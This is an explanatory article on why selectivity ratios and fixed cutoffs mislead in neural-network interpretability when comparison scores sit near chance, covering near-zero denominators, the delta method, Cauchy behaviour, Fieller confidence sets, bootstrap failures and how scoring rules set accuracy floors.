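# Statistical pitfalls of ratio metrics and fixed thresholds near chance in interpretability

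## How localization claims are measured

Researchers use selectivity ratios to argue that one part of a neural network serves a particular task. They measure how much the part matters for that task and for a comparison task, then divide the first result by the second. If the ratio exceeds a fixed cutoff, such as 2, they conclude that they have found where the network performs the task. Dividing causes few problems when both measurements are far from what guessing or noise would produce, but the ratio becomes unreliable when the comparison score is close to chance or zero. Researchers who hope for a clean result want the comparison score to be in that range.

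Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call localization a basic goal of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations by which a network produces its outputs. Localization means finding which parts of a model are responsible for which functions. A localization claim has two parts: a behaviour depends mainly on a small, identified set of components, and those components matter less for other behaviours. Selectivity ratios are evidence for the second part.

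### Components, circuits and the tools for testing them

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can single out and intervene on. Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. Each layer has two kinds of component that add to these numbers. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and MLP blocks transform the information at a single position. A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input.

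Researchers also work with smaller units: a single neuron inside an MLP block, a direction (a fixed weighted combination of many activations), or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that breaks activations down into many units, only a few of which are active at once. The choice of unit greatly changes the size of the search. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks in each model they studied, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

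A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, said to carry out a behaviour. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to a circuit of attention heads, which Zhang and Nanda later re-examined. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the end of the sentence.

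Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, to see what the model can no longer do. In one experiment, Li and Subramani zeroed the components that were in a model's addition circuit but not in the circuit for a second task. On average, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Activation patching is gentler, because it replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different input. Zhang and Nanda explain it with three runs of a model:

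1. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activations. This is the clean run.
2. The researcher runs it on "The Colosseum is in". This is the corrupted run, and the model should answer "Rome".
3. The researcher repeats the Colosseum run, but with one component's activation swapped for the stored one from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for producing the answer. The change is usually partial, so researchers track a continuous measure such as the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" before it converts the scores into probabilities.

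A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a component's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys early probing work, in which researchers tested, for instance, whether they could recover the length of a sentence from a layer's activations alone. Because probing involves no intervention, a high score shows that the information is present but not whether the rest of the network uses it.

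### Why an effect on one task is not enough

If ablating an attention head stops a model from solving addition problems, the head evidently matters for addition, but so would any component that everything passes through. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, part of an online framework for judging claims about circuits, compares such a component to a factory's power line. Cutting the line stops production, but the line has no part in how the factory makes any particular product.

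Some components in real networks strongly influence the output whatever the task, such as the first MLP block in GPT-2. For this reason, when Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts, they set aside the large effects they found in the first three layers.

One common precaution is a matched random control, in which the researcher applies the same intervention to randomly chosen components of the same number and type. This rules out the possibility that removing any set of that size would have done as much damage. It does not rule out the possibility that the circuit contains components many tasks depend on, since a random set will mostly miss them. Li and Subramani ran into this problem with circuits they extracted for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. When the units were heads and MLP blocks, ablating the circuit clearly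 did more damage than ablating a matched random set on five of the six tasks, so those five circuits passed by the usual standard.

They then compared the circuits and found that ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did, or 5.4 points more when they used a second method to pick the components. The circuits overlapped heavily. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six tasks' circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. When the units were single neurons, the gaps were much larger, at 29.4 and 26.8 points. So ablating a set of components can lower a task's accuracy a lot, and by more than ablating a random set does, even when the set is barely specific to that task.

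A related problem affects interventions on directions. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option, then looked for traces of this hint in the computation behind the model's explanation of its answer. In the strongest case, a direction predicted the hint almost perfectly, and intervening on it moved the output more than intervening on a geometrically matched random direction, which would ordinarily count as a finding. But Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction in the same way to scrambled labels, so that it carried no information about which option the expert had endorsed, and intervening on that direction produced 61 to 76% of the effect.

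A localization claim needs an off-task comparison, which is the same measurement on a task that the component is not supposed to serve. Neuropsychologists, who infer the functions of brain regions from injuries, ask for a stricter test called a double dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs ability X but not Y, and damage to region B impairs Y but not X. Mechanistic Validity applies this idea to networks using a grid with circuits as rows and tasks as columns, where each cell records how much ablating that circuit hurts that task. If the claims are right, the large numbers lie on the diagonal, which pairs each circuit with its own task. A row of uniformly large numbers means that the circuit is a bottleneck.

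According to Mechanistic Validity, most papers report how ablating a circuit affects its own task but not how it affects other tasks. A researcher who also measures a second task has an on-task effect and an off-task effect, and has to decide how to compare them.

### Three ratios under one name

One way to compare them is to divide, but researchers divide different things and call the result "selectivity" or "specificity" in every case. Write p_on and p_off for the scores on the two tasks, and c for the chance level, the score expected from a system with no relevant information. Write D_on and D_off for the drops that an ablation causes, meaning the intact model's score minus the score after the ablation. There are three forms in circulation:

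- Form A, raw scores: p_on / p_off
- Form B, scores above chance: (p_on − c) / (p_off − c)
- Form C, drops under ablation: D_on / D_off

Form A is the simplest and needs only the two scores. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C3 — Task Specificity* uses a ratio of this kind. In its worked example, a component scores 0.48 on the target task and 0.10 on the control task, giving a ratio of 4.8. If the control score had been 0.45, the ratio would have been 1.07, and the component would look general-purpose.

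Form B subtracts the chance score from both scores before dividing. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them right, and it seems wrong to credit a component with that half. Researchers can also subtract a baseline other than chance, such as the score of a random vector. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* describes a researcher who takes a score of 0.48 as evidence of a causal relationship when a random vector would have scored 0.44, only 0.04 less. The result of form B then depends on which baseline the researcher picks.

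Form C applies when there is an intervention. If ablating a head takes accuracy from 80% to 50% on one task and from 80% to 70% on another, the drops are 30 and 10 points and the ratio is 3. The chance level cancels when one score is subtracted from another on the same task, so it does not appear in the formula. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotion in a model that handles both images and text, uses a ratio of this form. The researchers weakened the neurons they had tied to one emotion, measured how much worse the model became at recognizing it, and divided that loss by the average size of the change for the other three emotions. They required a ratio above 1, a minimum loss on the target emotion, and an effect larger than that of the best matched control.

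In one variant, Barez and colleagues define specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on all tested behaviours, including the target. With a single control task, this is form C on another scale, so a ratio of 2 becomes a share of two thirds and a ratio of 9 becomes nine tenths. Unlike the ratio, which has no upper limit, the share cannot exceed 1.

Papers also measure localization with difference scores and recovered fractions. Difference scores, such as the gaps that Li and Subramani report, are the on-task score or effect minus the off-task or control one. A recovered fraction is the share of the gap between a corrupted run and the full model that a patched component or a circuit restores, (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted). Papers on circuits often call it normalized faithfulness.

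### An example with 200 questions

In a hypothetical example with typical numbers, a researcher suspects that one attention head serves a particular task and trains a probe on the head's activations to answer four-option questions. The researcher has 200 questions for that task and 200 for a comparison task, the same number per task that Li and Subramani used to measure accuracy. Guessing would get 25% right.

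The probe answers 120 of the on-task questions correctly and 54 of the off-task ones.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On-task score | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| Off-task score | 54 / 200 | 27% |
| Form A | 60 / 27 | 2.2 |
| Form B | (60 − 25) / (27 − 25) | 17.5 |
| Difference score | 60 − 27 | 33 points |

Form C can't be calculated here because the researcher has not ablated anything. The other figures come from the same 400 answers. The researcher could report that the head is "about twice as selective" for its task or "more than seventeen times as selective", and both statements would be arithmetically correct.

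### A criterion that asks for a near-zero score and a ratio

Researchers have not settled which of these numbers to report. Mechanistic Validity, the most detailed attempt to set rules, lists about 27 criteria that a claim about a circuit should meet, grouped into five types of validity. The site's overview of the criteria is dated 16 May 2026, and the home page names no author, so readers can judge the criteria only by the arguments given for them.

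*Mechanistic Validity* gives the relevant rule in Criterion I3 (Specificity). Its worked example tests the claim that an MLP block carries information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which determines the choice between "runs" and "run". The test uses interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often swapping in the block's activation from another sentence changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. As a control, the researcher repeats the test for whether the object is singular or plural. To pass, the block must score high for the subject and close to zero for the object. The researcher must also report both scores and their ratio.

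In the example, the subject score of 0.48 and the control score of 0.04 satisfy the criterion, and their ratio is 12. If the control score were 0.01, the block would still pass with the same subject score, but the ratio would be 48. If the control score were exactly zero, the cleanest result the pass condition allows, the ratio would be undefined.

The framework is also inconsistent about the form of the ratio. This example uses raw scores, so its ratio is form A. But Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity*, which formally defines the same criterion, uses a version of form C. It divides the fraction of the target behaviour that an ablation destroys by the fraction of the control behaviour that it destroys. A ratio above 1 passes, and one above 3 counts as strong. The same component and pair of tasks could therefore meet the specificity criterion under one definition and fail it under the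 other. A separate rule, Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E3 — Selectivity*, divides an intervention's on-task effect by its off-task effect and suggests 2 as the pass mark.

According to the notes on the formal definition, no published circuit paper had reported a formal specificity ratio against a related task, so there is little precedent for settling the question.

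## What happens to a ratio when its denominator is near zero

In the example with 200 questions per task, the on-task score was 35 points above chance and the off-task score was 2 points above chance, so the form B ratio was 17.5. Two points is four questions, so if the probe had missed four more off-task questions, its off-task score would have been exactly at chance and the ratio would be undefined. If it had missed eight more, the ratio would be −17.5.

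| Off-task questions correct | Score above chance | Form B, with the on-task score fixed at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 4 points | 8.75 |
| 54 | 2 points | 17.5 |
| 52 | 1 point | 35 |
| 51 | 0.5 points | 70 |
| 50 | 0 | undefined |
| 49 | −0.5 points | −70 |
| 46 | −2 points | −17.5 |

The count can easily change by four without any change in the attention head, because the 200 questions are only a sample of those the researcher could have asked. The standard error measures how far a score typically differs from its long-run value because of this sampling. For a share p of n questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 3.1 points for the off-task score and 3.5 for the on-task one. The denominator is therefore 2 points, with a standard error of 3.1.

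Suppose the probe's true off-task accuracy is 27% and the researcher keeps drawing fresh sets of 200 questions. The probe will get 50 or fewer right in about 29% of these sets. The ratio will be undefined in about 5% of the sets and negative in the other 24%.

Form A is much steadier on the same answers because its denominator is 27 points, far from zero. Its value of 2.2 has a standard error of about 0.3. But form A also becomes unstable when the raw control score is close to zero, as Mechanistic Validity's Criterion I3 requires. Form C becomes unstable when an ablation does little damage to the comparison task, which is the result the researcher hopes for.

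### Why the usual error bar fails

The numerator is a, the denominator is b, R is the ratio a/b, and s_a and s_b are the standard errors of a and b. In the example, a is 35, b is 2, s_a is 3.46 and s_b is 3.14, all in percentage points.

The usual way to put an error bar on a ratio is the delta method, which treats the ratio as a straight-line function of a and b near their measured values. Carnegie Mellon University's *Approximations for Mean and Variance of a Ratio* derives it in a few steps. Raising a by one point raises the ratio by 1/b, and raising b by one point lowers it by about a/b². Multiply each slope by the error it applies to, square the results and add them, with a correction for errors that move together:

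Var(a/b) ≈ (a²/b²) × [s_a²/a² + s_b²/b² − 2 cov(a, b)/(ab)]

The covariance, cov(a, b), is positive if a and b tend to come out too high in the same samples. Here it is zero because the two tasks use separate questions. The other two terms are squared coefficients of variation (CVs), where a CV is a standard error divided by the quantity it belongs to. The CV is 0.10 for the numerator and 1.57 for the denominator.

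With these values, the formula gives the ratio a standard error of 27.5 and a 95% interval from −36 to 71. The denominator accounts for 99.6% of the variance, so asking more on-task questions would hardly narrow the interval.

That wide interval is wrong in shape as well as size. At b = 2, the straight-line approximation falls by 8.75 for every point that b rises. If the off-task score were one standard error higher, the line would put the ratio at −10, when it would really be 6.8. If the score were one standard error lower, the line would put the ratio at 45, when it would really be −31 because the denominator would be negative. The approximation only works if b stays in a region where the curve a/b is nearly straight, and here a typical error can move b across zero.

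In *Ratios*, a guide to confidence limits for psychologists and neuroscientists, Franz (2007) accepts the delta method when the denominator's coefficient of variation is below 1/3, which means the denominator is more than three standard errors from zero. The denominator in the example doesn't meet this criterion because it is only 0.64 standard errors from zero.

Franz also found several published studies that used a shortcut he calls the zero-variance method. It divides the numerator and its standard error by the measured denominator, as if the denominator were known exactly. For the probe, this gives a ratio of 17.5 with an interval from 14.1 to 20.9, which looks precise but leaves out nearly all of the uncertainty. A researcher uses the same method when they divide every on-task result by one fixed control score and take error bars from the on-task results alone.

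### Bias, and an average that does not exist

A noisy denominator also shifts the ratio's average, because an error that shrinks the denominator raises the ratio by more than an equal error in the other direction lowers it. Suppose the off-task score is equally likely to come out 1.5 points too high or 1.5 points too low. The denominator is then 3.5 or 0.5, and the ratio is 10 or 70. These average 40, although the ratio of the true values is 17.5.

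Extending the delta method by one more term gives an approximation for the size of this bias. Write μ_a and μ_b for the true values and ρ for the correlation between the errors in a and b. Carnegie Mellon University derives a formula that rearranges to:

E[a/b] ≈ (μ_a/μ_b) × (1 + CV_b² − ρ CV_a CV_b)

The 1 stands for the ratio of the true values. CV_b² is the upward bias from noise in the denominator. It grows with the square of the relative error, from 1% at a CV of 0.1 to 11% at a CV of 1/3. The last term reduces the bias if the errors in a and b are positively correlated, because a numerator that rises with the denominator partly cancels the effect. The errors can be correlated this way when, for instance, a researcher estimates a baseline from data and subtracts the same estimate from both scores.

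For the probe, ρ is zero and CV_b² is 2.46, so the formula gives an average ratio of 17.5 × 3.46, or about 61. This estimate is unusable because the formula relies on each term in the expansion being smaller than the last, and here the first correction is more than twice the term it corrects.

The exact average does not exist, because the ratio is undefined whenever the probe gets exactly 50 off-task questions right, which happens in about one sample in twenty. If the researcher discards those samples, the remaining ratios average about 6, since the large negative values cancel most of the large positive ones. By comparison, the formula gives 61, and the ratio of the true values is 17.5.

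The problem remains with a continuous measure such as the logit difference, even though it is almost never exactly zero. Suppose the denominator is about equally likely to fall anywhere in a small region around zero. Values between 0.1 and 1 are ten times as common as values between 0.01 and 0.1, but they produce ratios a tenth as large, so both ranges contribute equally to the average size of the ratio. The range from 0.001 to 0.01 contributes the same amount again, as does each smaller range, so the average size is infinite, and so is the variance.

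Statisticians have proposed corrections to the ratio estimate, but Franz reports that in practice they do little better than the plain ratio. Whether the researcher divides before or after averaging matters more. *Mean and variance of ratio estimators used in fluorescence ratio imaging*, a microscopy paper from 2000, finds that the mean of the individual ratios from repeated measurements is biased, while the ratio of the two means loses its bias as the sample grows.

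In Franz's simulations with normally distributed measurements, averaging individual ratios gave less accurate confidence intervals with 500 pairs of measurements than with 20, because the bias stayed while the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Trimming the most extreme ratios made the estimates less variable but did not remove the bias. The equivalent mistake in interpretability is to compute a selectivity ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. Averaging the effects first and dividing once is safer, though it does not help if the average denominator is close to zero.

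### The Cauchy distribution

If a head carries no information about either task, its probe performs at chance on both. For each task, the score minus chance then has a true value of zero and is approximately normal, with the same standard error for both tasks. The ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero and equal spread follows the standard Cauchy distribution, whose density at t is 1/(π(1 + t²)).

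This density looks like a bell curve with thick tails. A normal variable is almost never more than five standard deviations from its mean, but a standard Cauchy variable is beyond ±10 about 6% of the time and beyond ±100 about 0.6% of the time. Making a large cutoff ten times larger makes values beyond it only about ten times rarer, so the distribution has no mean or variance.

Averaging does not help either. As Franz explains, the mean of any number of independent Cauchy variables has the same Cauchy distribution as a single one. A researcher who averaged the form B ratios of 50 uninformative heads would get a number as erratic as the ratio of any one of them. A scan of a whole model covers hundreds of heads, so a few will have impressive ratios by chance.

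Most heads worth reporting have a clearly nonzero numerator, so the pure Cauchy case is an extreme. Marsaglia (2006), in *Ratios of Normal Variables*, covers the general case. He shows that any ratio of jointly normal variables can be shifted and rescaled into the form (A + x)/(B + y), where x and y are independent standard normal variables. If the numerator and denominator are independent, A and B are their true values divided by their standard errors.

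The density of this ratio is the Cauchy density multiplied by another function. Broda and Kan trace the formula for correlated normal variables to a 1932 paper by Edgar Fieller, and also point to Hinkley's 1969 paper. In that paper, Hinkley disputed that the general case reduces to Marsaglia's standard form, but according to Marsaglia, Hinkley later published a correction.

Because of the Cauchy factor, the ratio has no mean, however large B is. But if B is large, extreme values are so rare that a researcher can ignore them. By Marsaglia's practical rule, the ratio is approximately normal if B is above 4 and A is below about 2.26. For such cases he computes a "practical" mean by excluding denominators more than four standard deviations below their average. At B = 5, his formula gives a practical mean 4.6% above A/B, close to the 4% from the bias formula, so the approximations are sound when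 the denominator is that far from zero.

If the measured values are the true ones, the probe has A = 10.1 and B = 0.64, and it fails both conditions. The density of its ratio has two humps, one on each side of zero, so a mean and a standard error describe it poorly, even as rough guides.

### Fieller's confidence sets

Fieller found a way to get valid confidence limits by testing each candidate value of the ratio without dividing by b. He set out the method in full in 1954.

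Suppose the true ratio is R. Then the true numerator equals R times the true denominator, and the quantity a − Rb should be zero apart from noise. With independent errors its variance is s_a² + R² s_b². The 95% confidence set keeps every R for which a − Rb is within z = 1.96 standard errors of zero:

(a − Rb)² ≤ z² (s_a² + R² s_b²)

Since a − Rb is a sum of normal variables, it is well behaved even if b is zero. (Fieller's original version replaces 1.96 with a value from Student's t-distribution, which makes almost no difference with 200 questions.) Putting in the probe's numbers gives:

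(35 − 2R)² ≤ 3.84 × (12.0 + 9.86 R²)

Expanding both sides and collecting terms turns this into 33.9 R² + 140 R − 1,179 ≥ 0. The left side is zero at R = 4.2 and R = −8.3 and negative in between. The confidence set therefore has two separate pieces, R ≤ −8.3 and R ≥ 4.2.

This set describes the evidence correctly, although it looks like a mistake. For a candidate ratio of R = 100, a − Rb is −165 with a standard error of 314, so the data are compatible with that ratio. They are also compatible with a ratio of a million. As R grows, the numerator matters less, and the test becomes one of whether b differs from zero by more than 1.96 standard errors. If it does not, the data cannot rule out arbitrarily large ratios. The set includes negative ratios because the true off-task accuracy could be slightly below chance (25%). If the researcher has good reason to think that it cannot be below chance,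 the set reduces to ratios of at least 4.2.

When R = 2, a − Rb is more than four standard errors from zero, so the data rule out a true ratio of 2. They do not distinguish the observed ratio of 17.5 from 5 or 500. The delta method's interval of −36 to 71 wrongly includes 2 and excludes 500.

Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, restate Fieller's result as a picture. Plot the denominator on the horizontal axis and the numerator on the vertical one. The ratio is then the slope of a line from the origin to the measured point, here (2, 35). Draw an ellipse around the point whose width and height match the 95% intervals for b and a. The confidence set contains the slopes of all lines through the origin that touch the ellipse, and there are three possibilities:

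- **Bounded set.** The ellipse does not reach the vertical axis, so b is significantly different from zero. The slopes form an ordinary interval.
- **Two-piece set.** The ellipse crosses the vertical axis but does not contain the origin. The lines that touch it include the vertical one, whose slope is infinite.
- **All-inclusive set.** The ellipse contains the origin. Every line through the origin touches it, so the data exclude no ratio at all.

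The probe's ellipse crosses the vertical axis well above the origin. Lines through the origin that touch the ellipse start at a slope of 4.2, steepen to vertical, then lean the other way until the slope is −8.3. The two pieces, slopes above 4.2 and slopes below −8.3, are therefore one continuous range of steep lines.

If the probe had answered 80 of the off-task questions correctly, or 40%, the ratio would be 35/15, or 2.3, and Fieller's set would be bounded, running from 1.5 to 4.4. This interval extends more than twice as far above the estimate as below it because the ratio changes faster as the denominator shrinks. It contains 2, so the ratio would not clearly pass a cutoff of 2, while the far noisier ratio of 17.5 does.

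If the probe had scored 28% on-task and 27% off-task, with chance at 25%, the ratio of the margins above chance would be 1.5. But both scores would be well within the noise of guessing, and the confidence set for the ratio would include every value.

Raw ratios with small denominators follow the same pattern. In Mechanistic Validity's example for Criterion I3, scores of 0.48 and 0.04 give a ratio of 12. If each score came from 200 independent trials, Fieller's interval would run from about 7 to 38. That interval would be enough to call the effect specific, but it would be too wide to rank the component against another with a ratio of 20.

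A simpler method avoids the quadratic equation. A researcher computes separate 97.5% intervals for the numerator and the denominator, then takes every possible ratio of a value in the first to a value in the second. Von Luxburg and Franz prove that this set contains the true ratio at least 95% of the time. For the probe, the set contains all values that are at least 3.0 or at most −5.4. It is somewhat wider than Fieller's set and also has two pieces.

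### Why the bootstrap does not solve the problem

Many researchers would use a percentile bootstrap instead of algebra. For each task, they would draw 200 answers at random from the 200 they have, allowing repeats. They would then compute the ratio and repeat the whole process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results would be the confidence interval.

For the probe, about 5% of these resamples have an undefined ratio. If the software drops them, the interval runs from about −70 to about 70. These limits are the ratios for 49 and 51 correct answers, the two counts nearest to chance (see the table at the start of this section). They therefore depend on how much one question changes the accuracy, and neither is a meaningful bound on the true ratio. Like the delta method's interval, this one includes 2, which the data rule out, and excludes 500, which is consistent with the data.

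More resamples would not fix this. Franz points out that bootstrap intervals can be wrong when the statistic has no finite variance, as here, and that they always have finite ends even though the correct interval may not. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables*, proved that in a class of related problems no confidence interval can have both a positive confidence level and a finite expected length. Franz applies this result to ratios. If the denominator may be arbitrarily close to zero, any method that always returns finite limits can miss the true ratio far more often than its stated 5%.

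Large experiments can have this problem too. Dufour (1994) studied it in econometrics, where the simplest form of instrumental variables, a common method for estimating causal effects, divides one estimate by another. He showed that the probability that standard confidence intervals contain the true value, called their coverage, can fall to zero, and that bootstrapping does not fix this.

Hwang (1995), in *Fieller's Problems and Resampling Techniques*, found that ordinary bootstrap intervals covered the true ratio too rarely, and proposed a bootstrap that closely mimics Fieller's sets. The researcher resamples the standardized version of a − Rb instead of the ratio, uses the resulting critical values in place of 1.96, and then solves Fieller's inequality. The set can then be unbounded when the denominator is not clearly different from zero. In Franz's simulations this version performed as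 well as Fieller's method unless samples were very small, and Franz recommends it for data that are far from normal. The ordinary bootstrap also did well when the denominator was clearly different from zero.

Franz's reanalysis of a published experiment shows how much the choice of method can matter. One of its ratios had a denominator that was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's method put that ratio's upper confidence limit at 498, while every other method he tried put it below 10.

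Reporting a ratio only when its Fieller set is bounded undermines the 95% coverage guarantee. The guarantee applies across all samples, including those that give unbounded sets, which contain the true ratio more often than bounded sets do. Franz points out that among the bounded sets alone, the share that contain the true ratio can be arbitrarily low. A paper that lists selectivity ratios only for components with bounded intervals has made this selection, even if unintentionally.

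### How many questions it would take

Asking more off-task questions shrinks the standard error. To put the denominator k standard errors from zero, a researcher needs

n = k² × p(1 − p)/(p − c)²

questions, where p is the true off-task accuracy and c is the chance level. If p is 27% and c is 25%, the requirements are as follows.

| Aim | Standard errors from zero | Off-task questions needed |
|---|---|---|
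| Denominator reaches the 5% significance threshold | 1.96 | about 1,900 |
| Franz's rule for using the delta method or an ordinary bootstrap | 3 | about 4,400 |
| Marsaglia's condition on the denominator | 4 | about 7,900 |
| Denominator has a relative error of 10% | 10 | about 49,000 |

The first row is a bare minimum, because with 1,900 questions the denominator would be significant in only about half of all samples. The measured score is as likely to fall below its true value as above it. A bounded interval can still be very wide. If the researcher asked 2,000 off-task questions and again measured 27%, with the on-task result unchanged, Fieller's interval would run from 8.5 to about 645.

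With 49,000 off-task questions, roughly 250 times the original number, the denominator's relative error would be about the same as the numerator's with 200 questions. The ratio's relative error would then be about 14%.

Halving the gap between the off-task score and chance roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. At a true accuracy of 30%, about 320 questions would bring the denominator to 1.96 standard errors, but at 26% it would take about 7,400. The researcher does not know the true gap in advance, and a measured gap of 2 points with a standard error of 3.1 is a poor basis for planning the next experiment.

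If the head carries no information about the comparison task, the true gap is zero, and the measured denominator will be within 1.96 standard errors of zero in about 95% of samples, however many questions are used. Larger samples bring the denominator closer to zero, which makes the ratio larger in magnitude. With an on-task score 35 points above chance and 200 off-task questions, the ratio would typically be about 17 or −17. With 20,000 questions, it would typically be about 170 or −170 for the same head and the same two tasks.

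## Why a task performed at chance is a poor comparison

Even without sampling noise, a selectivity ratio can mislead if the model performs near chance on the comparison task. Suppose that ablating a head lowers accuracy on the target task by 30 points, and that the intact model scores 27% on a four-option comparison task. Guessing would still score 25%, so the ablation can lower comparison accuracy by only about 2 points, and the form C ratio will be about 15 or higher. The ratio will be this high whether the head serves only the target task or the ablation has wrecked the whole model.

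On another comparison task, the intact model might score 80%. The same ablation could lower the score by 30 points there too, and the ratio would be 1.

| Off-task score of the intact model | Points it can lose before reaching 25% | Lowest ratio, given a 30-point on-task drop |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 2 | 15 |
| 30% | 5 | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 2 |
| 55% | 30 | 1 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.55 |

With a cutoff of 2 and chance at 25%, any component whose ablation lowers the on-task score by 30 points passes automatically if the intact model scores 40% or less on the comparison task. In general, a component passes a cutoff of k regardless of its off-task effect if the intact model's off-task score is at most c + D_on/k, where c is the chance score and D_on is the on-task drop.

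Once a score reaches its floor, the lowest value it can take in practice, it cannot show further damage. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) encountered a floor in *Math Neurosurgery* when they tested weights they had identified as specific to mathematics. They set to zero the weights that mattered most on maths problems, except those that also mattered for reading comprehension or general knowledge. The models could then no longer solve maths problems, but did about as well on other tasks as when random weights were removed.

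One of the other tasks was MuTual, a multiple-choice test of reasoning about dialogue. MuTual scores stayed the same whichever weights the researchers removed, and they concluded that the models had been guessing all along. They could tell because they had also tried a cruder method, which removes the top maths weights without sparing those that other tasks need. It ruined the models' reading comprehension and general knowledge but left MuTual scores unchanged, so MuTual could not have revealed any damage. The reading comprehension and general knowledge tests did detect the damage, so the small losses on them under the selective method are informative.

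For probes, an off-task score at chance is the result a researcher hopes to see, because it suggests that the head carries no information about the comparison task. But the score is informative only if a probe on some other component does well on that task. If no probe anywhere in the model beats chance, the comparison task may be too hard.

### The ceiling on a ratio of raw scores

Form A divides the raw on-task score by the raw off-task score. If the off-task score is at the chance level c, the ratio is p_on/c, which cannot exceed 1/c because p_on cannot exceed 1.

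| Answer options | Chance level | Highest possible ratio | On-task score needed for a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 20% |

A cutoff of 2 therefore requires 100% accuracy on yes-or-no questions but only 20% on ten-option ones. A head that scores 90% on yes-or-no questions fails with a ratio of 1.8, while a head that scores 25% on ten-option questions passes with 2.5.

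Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) worked around this ceiling in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*. Their method samples ablation patterns in proportion to how well a network still performs under them. If performance were measured by accuracy, p, with a baseline of 50%, a pattern that left accuracy at 95% would be sampled only about twice as often as one that reduced the network to chance. They used the odds, p/(1 − p), instead, so the first pattern was sampled about 20 times as often.

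Odds have no upper limit, but the odds ratio against chance still depends on the answer format. The odds of guessing correctly are 1 with two options, 1/3 with four and 1/9 with ten, so 95% accuracy gives an odds ratio of 19, 57 or 171 respectively. At 100% accuracy the odds are infinite.

In *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), Repantis, Singh and colleagues divide a document search system's success rate by that of a random selection, then take the logarithm. In one collection, about 5% of the documents were relevant to each query, so 100 random documents would include a relevant one about 99% of the time. Two systems succeeded on essentially every query, and their ratios were about 1.01, the maximum possible. In a collection of 8.84 million passages, systems that found the relevant passage 85.7% and 98.7% of the time had ratios of roughly 7,600 and 8,700. The difference in ratios between the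 two collections comes almost entirely from the chance level.

### How decoding sets the floor

The chance level of 1/k for k options applies only if the model has to choose one of them. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and researchers use different rules to turn these probabilities into answers. The rule determines how low a damaged model's accuracy can fall.

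Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three ways of scoring MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. The test's original code takes the most probable of the letters A to D. HELM has the model write its answer. An early version of EleutherAI's evaluation harness compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. In Hugging Face's example, a model ranks the correct letter above the other three, but its most probable token overall is "Zygote", so the original code marks it correct and HELM marks it wrong.

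The three programs, which used slightly different prompts, scored GPT-NeoX-20B at 26.2%, 25.6% and 33.3%. If these were off-task scores and the on-task score were 35 points above chance, form B would give ratios of 29, 58 and 4.2 for the same model and questions.

Under the original rule, a model that has lost all relevant knowledge falls to about 25%. A model that writes its own answers can fall to zero, because it may stop producing option letters. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) counts a completed response without a valid option letter as incorrect. An intact model that scores 27% can then drop 27 points instead of 2, and the ratio for a 30-point on-task drop could be as low as 1.1. But the lost points would be hard to interpret, since a model that stops answering with a letter may still be able to identify the right option.

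Many researchers cannot choose which rule to use. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that HELM moved to written answers because many commercial models do not provide token probabilities.

A ratio is particularly hard to interpret if the two tasks have different floors. Christ and colleagues measured maths ability with problems that the models had to solve in writing, where a broken model scores zero. Most of their comparison tasks were multiple choice, where a broken model still earns points by guessing. General damage would therefore look somewhat specific to maths, which is one reason their comparison with the cruder method matters.

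Scoring rules also differ between studies that readers might want to compare. AlKhamissi and colleagues searched language models for units that support theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe or want) and scored answer options by their probabilities. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) extended that work but had the models write their answers. On three two-option tests of theory of mind, ablating units chosen for mathematics lowered scores more than ablating units chosen for theory of mind. Readers can't directly compare the size of these drops with the earlier ones, because a model that names neither option scores zero under the newer rule but would get about half the questions right by chance under the older one.

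The floor can also be higher than 1/k. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks using only the options. An ablation that destroyed a model's ability to read questions might leave this shortcut intact, so accuracy would fall by less than its distance from 1/k.

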